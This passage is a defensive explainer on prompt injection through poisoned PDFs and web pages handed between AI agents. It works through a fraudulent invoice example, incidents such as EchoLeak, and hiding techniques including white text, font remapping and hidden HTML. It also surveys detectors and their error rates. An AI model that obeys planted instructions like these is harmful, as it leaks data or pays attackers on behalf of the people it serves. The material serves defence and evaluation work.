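# Poisoned documents passed between AI agents: when to allow, block, restrict to read-only or quarantine them

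## Poisoned documents, agent handoffs and the four verdicts

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, decides the next step of a task and carries it out through other software. The model cannot open a file or move money by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result as text for the model to read. Companies now split some jobs among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. In a handoff, one agent passes its work to the next, and whatever it passes (a PDF, a web page, a summary, a memory entry) is called an artifact.

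Anyone who can put text into an artifact can try to steer the agent that reads it. A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows it as if it came from its user. A poisoned document is an artifact that contains a prompt injection or false content planted to mislead the agent. One defence is a safety layer, which is software outside the agent that inspects an artifact before the agent reads it and enforces a verdict. The layer can allow the artifact, restrict the agent to read-only mode, quarantine the artifact, or block it.

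### Why models mistake data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the document and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give a document less authority than the user. But the model has only learned this preference from examples, and nothing in it enforces the preference as a rule. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), models cannot reliably tell instructions from trusted people apart from data of unknown origin, and this weakness is a basic property of their architecture.

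The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the typed-in value to the database separately, so that the database never runs the value as a command. A language model receives the command and the data as ordinary prose in the same stream. As Brodt and colleagues note, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that "prompt injection is not SQL injection". Gavish (2026), who works on the Google security team that defends the company's office software, likewise writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one can "solve" and leave behind.

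How often models follow hidden instructions varies widely. Search Engine Journal reports a July 2026 study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real papers and ran them through ChatGPT and Gemini, collecting 42,000 outputs. Instructions to review the paper favourably, to refuse the task or to send the reviewer to an outside address worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes the opposite result. Its reporters gave ChatGPT a court motion containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When they asked about an injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The motion's instructions were clumsily worded, while the Turin team had designed its own to work. That probably accounts for much of the gap, but defenders cannot count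 on attackers being clumsy.

### One invoice and four verdicts

A company might pay its suppliers through three agents. The intake agent opens the mail, reads each invoice and records the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. The purchasing agent checks that record against what the company ordered and can edit the supplier list. The payments agent can send money.

A supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF with an extra line in white type on the white page. The line is a notice that the supplier's bank account has changed, with a new account number. Somebody with access to the supplier's mailbox could have added it without the supplier knowing. If the attack works, each agent does its usual job with the wrong account number, and the money goes to the attacker, who never has to break into the company's systems.

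A safety layer could sit at any handoff in this chain. Its verdicts differ in what they let the receiving agent read and do.

| Verdict | What the receiving agent can read | What the receiving agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The whole artifact, sometimes with a warning label on the text | Use all its tools |
| Read-only | The whole artifact | Read and analyse, without any tool that changes, sends or runs anything |
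| Quarantine | Nothing until a check ends in release, perhaps of a cleaned copy | Other work, while the artifact waits |
| Block | Nothing | Other work, without the artifact |

Suppose the layer acts just before the payments agent. If it allows the invoice, the agent can pay the new account at once. In read-only mode, the agent can compare the new account number with the one on file and report that they differ, but it cannot make the transfer. Quarantine holds the payment until a person or a program has examined the PDF. A block keeps the invoice out for good, which is right for this PDF but would hurt an honest supplier whose invoice the layer flagged by mistake.

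### Poisoned documents found so far

This trick predates most AI agents. In March 2023, the computer scientist Mark Riedl put white text on his web page that caused Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give false information about him. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for such text, describes this case and reports new examples in CVs, preprints, theses, a book chapter and personal homepages.

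The best-documented attack on a commercial product is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Ravia (2025) gives the firm's own account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the sequence in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with the company's own files. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a link in its answer, which the chat window fetches automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

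Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections missed this one because the email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague. Copilot could not send email, but the data still leaked when it displayed an answer. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly on June 11. Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The company found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak shows that one document could get past several layers of defence in a widely used product, but not how often criminals attempt such attacks.

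In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The team searched for known attack phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each hit, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were harmless, because articles and papers about prompt injection quote attackers' phrases. The real injections included pranks, site owners' instructions on how to summarise their pages, and attempts to promote a business. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners.

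Google repeated the scan on several monthly versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Its post gives no count for either month, so the increase cannot be used to work out a base rate (the share of all incoming artifacts that are poisoned). The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search that starts from known phrases will miss politely worded emails like the one in EchoLeak.

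In the same week Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had verified on live websites. One, similar to the invoice, was hidden in a page's source code and contained a complete PayPal payment of $5,000, with step-by-step directions for any agent that holds saved payment details. Sewani infers from this precision that the attacker meant it for immediate use, though he reports no agent that paid. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, concludes that such interference is already part of the web, and Infosecurity Magazine reports a fake software manual that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence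 key from a scammer.

Résumés are the only kind of document for which a large-scale count of poisoned documents exists. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 for prompt injection. The rate was 1.19% in a collection from July 2024 to November 2025, and 0.91% in one that went back to 2019. In the longer collection, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The team estimates that the number of résumés with injections still grew in the recent collection, because the total volume of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

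The 1% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate from hand checks that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 would be false. They still call the figure a conservative lower bound, since the detector must also miss some. They checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had both passed, and found nothing. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among them, so the real overall share could be a little under 1% or well above it.

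The content of the hidden text matters more for a safety layer. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no command, only invisible skills, keywords or invented experience. Based on the study's percentages, about 140 résumés in the whole collection, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening by language model was common, and probably meant them for ordinary keyword search. Résumés with hidden keywords still count as poisoned documents, because someone planted the keywords to mislead the software. Résumés are a poor guide to how many invoices are poisoned, because an applicant who pads a résumé risks rejection, while someone who redirects a supplier's payment commits fraud.

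Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, scattered instructions in three-point white type through a motion, telling any AI model to agree with him. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI Litigators Must Read Between the Lines Literally* dates the filing to July 24, 2026. The court's decision of August 6, quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), describes the text as invisible to a human reader and "fully legible to any software that reads the document's text". The attempt could not have worked because the court does not use AI to process filings. Someone at the court noticed odd patches of white space and looked closer. Judge Walter Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, which the law firm Alston & Bird says appears to be the first such sanction in the United States. His decision also cites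 a Brazilian case in which the court's own AI tool caught the hidden text. Brazil has had at least two such cases. A document from the bar association OAB-MT describes a labour claim in which the court punished the lawyers, and the regional labour court TRT-5 fined a party over a hidden command to grant every request.

### Why a handoff is harder than a single read

In the invoice chain, the purchasing agent may never open the PDF. The intake agent gives it a record with a supplier, an amount and an account number, and it has probably been instructed to work from such records. The stranger's line of hidden white text is now an entry in the company's own format. Nothing in the record shows which fields came from the visible page and which from the hidden line.

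The best clue to hidden text is also lost when the intake agent extracts the text from the page. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues built need the page itself, because they look for type too small or too pale to see, or compare the rendered page with the text that software extracts from it. The purchasing agent receives only the extracted text, so it can't run these checks, and there is no clerk to notice the odd white space on the page.

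Permissions make it worse. Sewani writes that "the impact scales with AI privilege", and in a chain of agents the last ones tend to have the most privilege. For example, a payments agent might be able to empty an account but read only what other agents send it. An attacker can still try to exploit it by emailing the intake agent, which reads mail from anyone and can do little harm itself. Brodt and colleagues treat this kind of movement, from agent to agent or from one application to another, as a separate stage in their seven-stage model of an attack.

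Summaries can also carry an attack onward. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at Forcepoint in which Gibney hid instructions in an email's code and took over a summariser that had no guard in front of it. The test involved a single agent, but a summary is the sort of thing one agent hands to another, and the next reader has little reason to suspect it.

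A handoff can also weaken an attack. If the intake agent passes on only four fixed fields, the handoff leaves out any hidden command. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why applicants prefer keywords to commands. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on résumé screening, likewise notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions where software sorts a résumé into fields before scoring it. But fields can still carry false data, such as a wrong bank account number. The intake agent can disregard every instruction in the PDF and still copy that number into the record, and a safety layer that searches the record for commands will find none.

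## What the safety layer inspects in a PDF or web page

The safety layer should start from the original file, because text extraction destroys some of the evidence needed to reach a verdict. The layer records the source, parses the file, removes anything that could run, extracts the text that the next agent's model will receive, and compares that text with the page as a person would see it. It then examines the wording, first with pattern rules that take little compute and then with a trained classifier or a second language model acting as a judge. None of the published designs described below covers the whole sequence.

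### Recording the source and opening the file

The record begins with the sender or web address, the time of arrival, and the agent or tool that fetched the artifact. The layer also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. The hash lets the layer prove later which file it checked and recognise an exact copy, but it can't show that the file is harmless.

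How much suspicion content deserves depends on its source. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises developers to treat web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile from the moment they enter a model's context. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of defences built into the software that runs an agent, labels each piece of incoming text with its source type and a trust level. Retrieved documents and tool results start at low trust, while messages from users and other agents start at medium.

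That default works poorly for handoffs. In the invoice chain, the PDF would enter with low trust when the intake agent opens it. But the record the intake agent writes would reach the purchasing agent with medium trust, although its account number comes from the same PDF. The evidence should therefore name the original source as well as the last sender.

Next the layer parses the file, or breaks it into its parts. A PDF contains drawing commands for each page, plus fonts, images, comments, layers that a viewer can switch on or off, and metadata such as the title and author. A web page contains text, style rules, scripts and comments that the browser never displays. Parsing reveals structural facts used in the verdict, such as that a line of text lies beyond the edge of the page. The layer may be unable to parse a damaged or encrypted file, and it should record that failure instead of treating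 the file as clean.

Active content is anything in the file that can run, such as a script or a command to open another program. It is more dangerous to the computer that opens the file than to the model that reads the text, so the layer removes it before displaying the page. On web pages, however, scripts often write the text that visitors see. If the layer deletes the scripts first, the page it compares may differ from the one visitors see, so it is safer to load the page with its scripts in an isolated browser.

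SafeHarness also deletes web-page comments and invisible characters at this stage. An attacker can put invisible characters inside a word to stop a pattern rule from recognising it. SafeHarness then converts unusual forms of letters to standard ones, using a Unicode procedure called NFKC. This converts full-width letters but not lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin. Deletion protects the agent but also destroys the evidence that someone planted a hidden comment. The layer should therefore work on a copy and log whatever it removes.

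### Why the extracted text and the visible page differ

A PDF viewer follows drawing commands to move to a position, choose a font and colour, and paint characters. Extraction software collects the characters without painting them, so it also picks up text that a reader can't see. White text is the best-known case. *PhantomLint* lists many others, including type too small to read, text underneath an image, fully transparent text, and text in a layer that is switched off. The PDF format also has a text mode that places characters on the page without painting them. On web pages, a style rule can hide a paragraph or push it thousands of pixels off the screen.

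A subtler attack uses fonts, which link each character code to a shape. An attacker can supply a font that links codes to the wrong shapes, so an invoice could display the supplier's real account number while text extraction returns a different one. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that researchers demonstrated this kind of mismatch against online document services before today's language models existed.

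A mismatch between the text stored in a PDF and what the page shows is useful evidence of an attack. Invisible text alone does not prove one, because scanners that produce searchable PDFs routinely put an invisible layer of recognised text over the picture of the page so that people can search and copy it. All the text in an honest supplier's scanned invoice may be invisible for this reason.

Extraction programs also differ in which text they extract. In the tests for *PhantomLint*, a common extraction tool skipped text in switched-off layers and text beyond the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT received both. A safety layer that uses one extractor can therefore approve a file whose hidden text reaches the agent through another. The safety layer needs to run the same extraction as the receiving agent and record the program and version used.

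Checking only the extracted text or only the visible page leaves gaps. If the layer checks only the extracted text, it can't tell an article that quotes an attack from a PDF that conceals one, and a politely worded hidden sentence looks like any other sentence. Checking only the visible page is worse for the invoice, because the line of white text is invisible there. A photograph inside a PDF can also contain written instructions that text extraction misses but a model able to read images will receive.

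### Comparing the two versions

The detector in *PhantomLint* compares the two versions one block of text at a time, using optical character recognition (OCR), which is software that reads letters from an image. It first searches the extracted text for wording similar to ten stock phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions or to approve a paper. When it finds a match, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block as an image and runs OCR on it. Suspicious words that appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR result count as hidden. The method does not depend on how the attacker hid the words. It caught the hidden prompt in all 26 synthetic test files, which covered the whole range of hiding techniques.

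The detector also did well on real documents. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, all false positives caused by OCR errors. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one. But most of those documents came from Google searches for phrases much like the ones on the detector's own list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch attacks that use other words.

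The detector would miss the invoice because a notice about a bank account resembles none of the ten phrases, so that block would never be compared with the page. A company that pays invoices would do better to compare every block and report every mismatch. That would expose the white line but cause more false alarms, since an OCR error anywhere on the page could trigger one. It would also take longer. Even with OCR limited to suspicious blocks, the detector took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, which is tolerable for a payment but slow for an agent that opens dozens of web pages in one task.

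Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector looks for signs of concealment in a PDF's drawing commands, such as white type or positions off the page, rather than reading an image of the page. It combines these signs with features of the extracted text. They tested it on artificial one-page PDFs, including invoices and receipts. The full collection has 29,322 files, about a third of which contain a hidden instruction. Many of the harmless files are matched controls made from the same base documents as the poisoned ones, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising how the researchers generated the attacks.

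On 2,919 held-out test files, the detector missed 2 of the 973 poisoned PDFs and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the poisoned files. The models that used only the drawing commands also did much worse than the combined detector, so combining evidence from structure and wording seems to improve detection.

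Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report 95.9% accuracy on a subset that pairs each poisoned file with its matched control, which implies about 80 errors. Two of these were the missed injections, so practically all the false alarms must have fallen on the 973 matched controls, at a rate of about 8%, and almost none on the unaltered originals. Real invoices pass through many programs that stamp, merge or compress them, and an 8% false alarm rate on such files would be hard to tolerate. It is unknown whether real files behave like the controls.

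The test is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an attacker who adapts. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data, performance sometimes collapsed. For messages spelled out by the first letters of words or lines, the detector ranked the poisoned file above its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A simple word-frequency model scored perfectly on the main test, but only because it relied on marker phrases the generator left behind. The study also excludes scans.

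Comparison is much less useful for a plain scan. The file contains only a picture, so the model's text and the text used to check it both come from OCR and will match. OCR can also read text that people can't. *PhantomLint* reports that its OCR program could read almost-white letters on a white background, so its detector blurs low-contrast areas. For scans, the layer should therefore record how faint or small each line is and mark the comparison as not done instead of passed.

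### Pattern rules and ordinary business language

Once the layer has the text, it can check it in almost no time with pattern rules that look for known attack wording. It can then explain its verdict by citing the rule that matched and the words that triggered it. These rules tend to miss subtle attacks, in which the planted text looks like a legitimate task. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detection library, on 8,276 attacks from three academic test sets. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of subtle ones.

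Most business documents are full of requests. Invoices, for example, contain payment requests and account numbers, so a rule broad enough to catch a fraudulent request will also catch legitimate ones. A trained classifier handles rewording better because it has learned from many examples, and it returns a score instead of a matched phrase. A language-model judge can also weigh the context, but it costs more and has to read the hostile text itself. The three designs below combine these checks in different ways.

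### SafeHarness: pattern rules, then a semantic filter

SafeHarness calls its inspection layer INFORM. It runs on everything that enters the agent's context, including tool results and messages from other agents. After hidden characters and comments are cleaned up, pattern rules check the text for known attack phrases. If a rule matches, INFORM sends the text to a judge model, which must return the factual content and leave out commands that try to override the system. The agent then receives the rewritten text with an "untrusted" tag. The tag makes a later layer check the agent's next tool call with a language model, even if simple rules would have approved it.

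By default, the judge receives only text that a pattern rule has flagged. A reworded attack that matches no rule never reaches it, even though Lin and colleagues present the judge as the answer to reworded attacks. An optional setting sends every input to the judge, which adds a model call each time.

Even with that option on, INFORM may not flag a short injection in a long file. It counts the judge's rewrite as a detection only if it changes more than 15% of the text. Cutting a 20-word injection from a 2,000-word contract changes about 1%, so the agent would receive the shorter text but the later layers would get no warning. The judge that checks tool calls has a similar limit, since its standard prompt includes only 500 characters of the task's context.

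The invoice's hidden line contains no command, so a judge told to keep facts and delete commands would probably keep it. INFORM also works on text without comparing it with a rendered page, so it cannot detect that the line was white.

The published results don't show how well INFORM works by itself, because Lin and colleagues tested all four layers of SafeHarness together. In one setup, with a DeepSeek model and poisoned tool results, the share of successful attacks fell from 43.5% without protection to 25.5% with all four layers on.

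### prompt-shield: several detectors and a choice of responses

The gate in prompt-shield intercepts each tool result before the model receives it and runs several kinds of detector on the text. It then sorts any findings into nine families of attack, such as data theft or misuse of tools. For each family or each tool, the operator chooses whether the gate blocks the result, flags it with extra information, or sanitises it by putting it inside a structure that marks it as quoted material. A company can therefore block suspicious text about payments while only flagging the same sort of text in a news summary.

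Two of the library's detectors try to go beyond matching fixed phrases. One borrows a method that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. It lines up the incoming text with 187 known attack phrases, gives points for identical words and slightly fewer for synonyms, and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. The text still scores high if an attacker swaps a few words or adds filler. The other detector looks for a change of author. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), measures features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, and raises an alarm if neighbouring windows differ sharply.

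Munirathinam tested both detectors against an attacker who knows how they work. The phrase detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none of 20 rewritten with synonyms missing from its lists. The author detector ignores any text under 100 tokens, so it missed all 20 attacks kept below that length. The complete set of detectors still caught all 20 of those short attacks, or 14 with the trained classifier turned off.

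In another test, closer to the invoice, Munirathinam generated 50 emails, meeting notes and other business documents from templates, and put attacks written in the same polite style into 30 of them. With the trained classifier off, the other detectors caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The author detector contributed nothing because the planted sentences matched the style around them. It also raised false alarms on pages that switch between lists and prose, as many invoices do. These are small tests by the library's own developer, but he reports its failures in unusual detail.

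Prompt-shield still combines its detectors' results crudely. The overall score is the highest confidence from any detector, plus a bonus when others agree. As Munirathinam acknowledges, the score doesn't account for how reliable each detector has been, and it counts the same clue twice when two detectors respond to the same words. The separate results are more useful than the overall score for deciding the verdict.

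### GitHub Next's harm gate: three votes and a coordinator

An injection can manipulate the judge model that is supposed to catch it. *Canary*, a gate from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, limits the damage by restricting what its judges can do. Three models each read the artifact under a written policy that defines harm for the task. They have no tools and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". A coordinator, which is ordinary software, checks that each answer has the right form and counts the votes. Two matching votes decide the outcome, and the gate blocks the artifact if the result is inconclusive.

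Three valid answers to a two-way question always produce a majority, so the default block matters when a model fails to answer or returns a malformed answer, perhaps because of something in the artifact. If the other two models disagree, the gate blocks the artifact.

A compromised detector in the harm gate can only cast a wrong vote, whereas a compromised judge in SafeHarness can pass an attacker's words on to the agent, because it rewrites text. GitHub Next also draws the detectors from different model families, so that one family's weakness does not decide the result. But all three detectors read the same hostile text, and one injection might fool two of them. The group lists tracking such shared failures as future work.

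The policy determines what the detectors look for. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update with two suspicious items: a note telling AI reviewers to call the update safe, and a new script that runs during installation. Detectors focus on the note under a prompt-injection policy and on the script under a malicious-software policy. Under a prompt-injection policy, they may well vote "harmless" on the invoice, because changing a bank account is not an attempt to steer the model. To flag it, they need a policy that defines an unexplained change of payment details as harm, and the information that the line was hidden.

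GitHub Next tested the gate on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The best combination of cheaper models, which used three, missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs. A single more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed 3. Neither setup blocked any harmless inputs. The combination processed about two-thirds more text because each detector reads the whole input, and the amount of extra text grows with file length. The inputs were changes to software packages and recorded conversations with models, and the harmless conversations were attack conversations with the injection removed. None of the inputs were PDFs, so the results may not carry over to invoices.

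The harm gate began with a lightweight preliminary check based on pattern rules, but the rules were brittle and raised too many false alarms, so the group is now trying out a trained classifier instead. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested several ready-made content filters for coding agents, using files with instructions in the body text, Word comments and metadata. He dropped the whole category as immature and too cumbersome. He tested only whether each tool worked at a basic level, so his results don't include a detection rate. He graded a result "mixed" if, for example, the agent did not obey an injection but repeated it in its output, which is relevant to handoffs because another agent might act on it.

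### The invoice's evidence record

The supplier's PDF arrives as an email attachment. The attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox and sent it from there, so the source check finds the usual address. Parsing reveals one line of white type, which appears in the extracted text but not in the OCR of the rendered page. The pattern rules find no attack phrase. The detectors then vote under a policy on payment fraud, and their input includes the mismatch between the extracted text and the OCR.

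The table gives the record that such an inspection should produce. The votes are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| Source and hash | Attachment from the supplier's usual address; time of arrival; hash of the original file; outside source, low trust |
| Parsing | One page; one line in white type, with its position on the page |
| Active content | None found, nothing removed |
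| Extraction | Full text including the white line; name and version of the extraction program |
| Comparison with the page | One line missing from the visible page: a notice of a new bank account, with the number |
| Pattern rules | No match |
| Judge models | Two votes "harmful" and one "harmless" under the payment-fraud policy |

Comparing the two versions of the page gives the strongest evidence. The record includes the hidden line and its position so that a person can open the original and confirm the finding in a few seconds. If the attacker had printed the new account number in ordinary black type, the two versions would have matched. The remaining clue would be outside the PDF, in the account number the company already has on file.

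## How often detectors flag harmless pages and miss injections

Any check in the invoice's evidence record can err by flagging a harmless artifact (a false positive) or passing a poisoned one (a missed injection). The false positive rate is the share of harmless artifacts that a detector flags. Recall is the share of poisoned artifacts that it flags, so a detector with 90% recall misses one injection in ten. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are poisoned, which depends partly on how common poisoned artifacts are (the base rate). A detector that does well in a test where half the files are poisoned can raise mostly false alarms in an office where hardly any are.

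Most detectors score each artifact and flag those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless files. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, measured one detector at two thresholds. At the lower one, it caught every attack in a set of 1,272 from NVIDIA but also flagged 27.1% of a set of harmless sentences containing words that attackers use. At the higher one, it flagged only 1.8% of the harmless sentences but caught only 12.4% of the attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as having 100% recall or a false positive rate under 2%, so either figure is of little use without the other, measured at the same threshold.

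### A gate between retrieved web pages and the model

In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested a detector that needs little compute as a gate for web pages that a search program fetches for a language model. The detector, Kev-4B, is a decision model, which answers fixed questions about a text with scores instead of writing prose. One question is whether the page gives instructions to an AI. If the score for that question is above 0.5, the gate drops the page before the language model reads it.

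The researchers built forum-style pages from 1,000 Reddit question threads and inserted an instruction into each in one of nine ways, from plain visible text to parts of the page code that a browser doesn't display. The instructions were harmless and easy to check, such as adding a marker word to the answer or switching language. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered each question from the pages the search program found. For 986 questions, those pages included the poisoned one. The attack success rate is the share of those 986 answers that followed the injected instruction.

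| Defence | Attack success rate | Successful attacks out of 986 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt | 27.9% | 275 |
| Warning and published mitigations | 13.6% | 134 |
| Warning, mitigations and the Kev-4B gate | 5.7% | 56 |

The paper's abstract gives 27.9% as the rate with no defence, but the prompt already included a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in the pages. Without that sentence, the rate was 30.9%. The published mitigations strip hidden elements from the page, convert unusual characters to standard ones, and ask the model to cite a source for every sentence.

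These averages hide large differences between the nine ways of inserting an instruction. The mitigations stopped almost every instruction in a hidden page element but barely affected instructions in visible text, which worked 43% of the time before and 42% after. With the gate added, visible instructions still worked 25% of the time. Deleting invisible characters made one kind of attack more successful. Invisible characters inside an instruction had garbled it for the answering model as well, so it worked on only 1 of 109 pages. After the clean-up deleted those characters, it worked on 35. The SafeHarness design also deletes invisible characters, so it needs a reliable detector after that step.

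The 5.7% applies only to the small answering model. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the injections more often, at a rate of 57.4% with the warning alone and 21.7% with the mitigations. Ghadamyari and Habibi did not test the larger model with the mitigations and the gate together.

The researchers measured false positives on harmless pages that contain instructions for human readers. The search program retrieved such pages 186 times, and the gate wrongly flagged them 4 times (2.15%). By a standard calculation (the Wilson interval), this result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 5.4%. The real uncertainty is wider because the calculation treats the pages as independent, but the researchers generated them all from eight templates.

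Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cut the attack success rate from 5.7% to 2.9%, but raised the false positive rate to 27.4%, or 51 of the 186 harmless pages. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge in place of Kev, cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and wrongly flagged 34 of those pages, but it costs about ten times as much per page. Its scores are almost always exactly 0 or 1, so an operator can't reduce its false alarms by moving the threshold.

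For ordinary questions with no attack page in the collection, adding the gate did no measurable harm. With the mitigations alone, 85.6% of answers addressed the question, compared with 86.2% when the gate was added.

Kev did better when it was given a page's HTML than when it was given the extracted plain text. When comparing a random attack passage with a random other passage, it scored the attack higher 94% of the time with HTML and 87% with plain text. Every other decision model that worked at all showed the same pattern. HTML probably helps because it shows when a sentence is in a hidden element, though part of the advantage may come from the HTML input covering more of the page than the plain-text excerpt. This kind of gate therefore belongs before the first agent, while the HTML is still available.

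### Why detectors flag harmless text

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, traced many false positives to single words. They picked out words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand. In one, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. A leading detector of the time flagged it as an attack because it gave "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence. The set, called NotInject, is now a common test for false positives, and Hashmi and colleagues took their harmless sentences from it.

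*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests newer detectors on NotInject, 750 ordinary texts, and 250 attacks of the kind that reach an agent through tool results. Karunanidhi develops one of the systems compared, Aegis, a memory store for agents that screens whatever an agent tries to save.

| Detector | Ordinary texts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks in tool results caught |
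|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern rules | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 3.9% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.4% | 4.1% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0% | 3.5% | 93.2% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 83.2% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 had few false positives, but it caught none of the attacks. The general-purpose language models struck the best balance between false positives and missed attacks, probably because they can consider the meaning of a whole sentence. Aegis caught 155 of the 250 attacks before it called a language model, but its filter for passwords and other secrets caught all of them, and its injection rules added none.

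NotInject consists of short artificial sentences, so a good score on it may not carry over to real text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, all on subjects such as computer security or how to instruct a model, and wrote 600 more. Their best detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, but 31.4% of the collected prompts and 48.1% of the ones they had written.

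The detectors may have learned the vocabulary and sentence forms of attacks instead of the intent, but this could be confirmed only for the simplest one, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words. In that detector, "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" all raise the attack score. A question about why a certain override phrase is dangerous scored 0.72 out of 1, and a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking scored 0.85. Sentence form also matters. The best detector flagged 59% of the collected prompts phrased as explicit instructions and 25% of the rest.

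Raising the threshold does little to reduce these errors, because the detector gives most of the wrongly flagged prompts scores close to 1. In one training run, it gave about 63% of all 1,472 harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or lower and about 32% a score of 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim tried every threshold while requiring an F1 score of at least 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect result). Under that requirement, the best detector still flagged an average of 22.6% of the collected prompts.

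More training examples helped only on text that resembled them. After the researchers added 419 harmless examples full of security language, the detector flagged 0.1% of the prompts they had written themselves, down from 48.1%, but it still flagged 31.0% of the collected prompts, down from 31.4%. In the email study, adding part of NotInject to the training data cut false positives on the rest of NotInject from 65.2% to 0.6%. The result for the collected prompts casts doubt on whether that improvement would carry over to a company's real mail, which may resemble the training examples much less than the rest of NotInject does.

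Shire and Kim also wrapped some of their harmless prompts in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. The best detector flagged 72% of these, compared with 38% of the full set without the wrapper. An intake agent that passes its invoice record as JSON could therefore cause false alarms through the format alone. Two of their detectors also flagged about 25% of harmless passages from European human rights cases but only about 1% of financial texts, so contracts may cause more false alarms than invoices.

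These are stress tests, so an ordinary office should expect lower rates. Companies whose agents handle security reports, software manuals or AI policies are the most likely to see rates this high.

### Flagging behaviour instead of text

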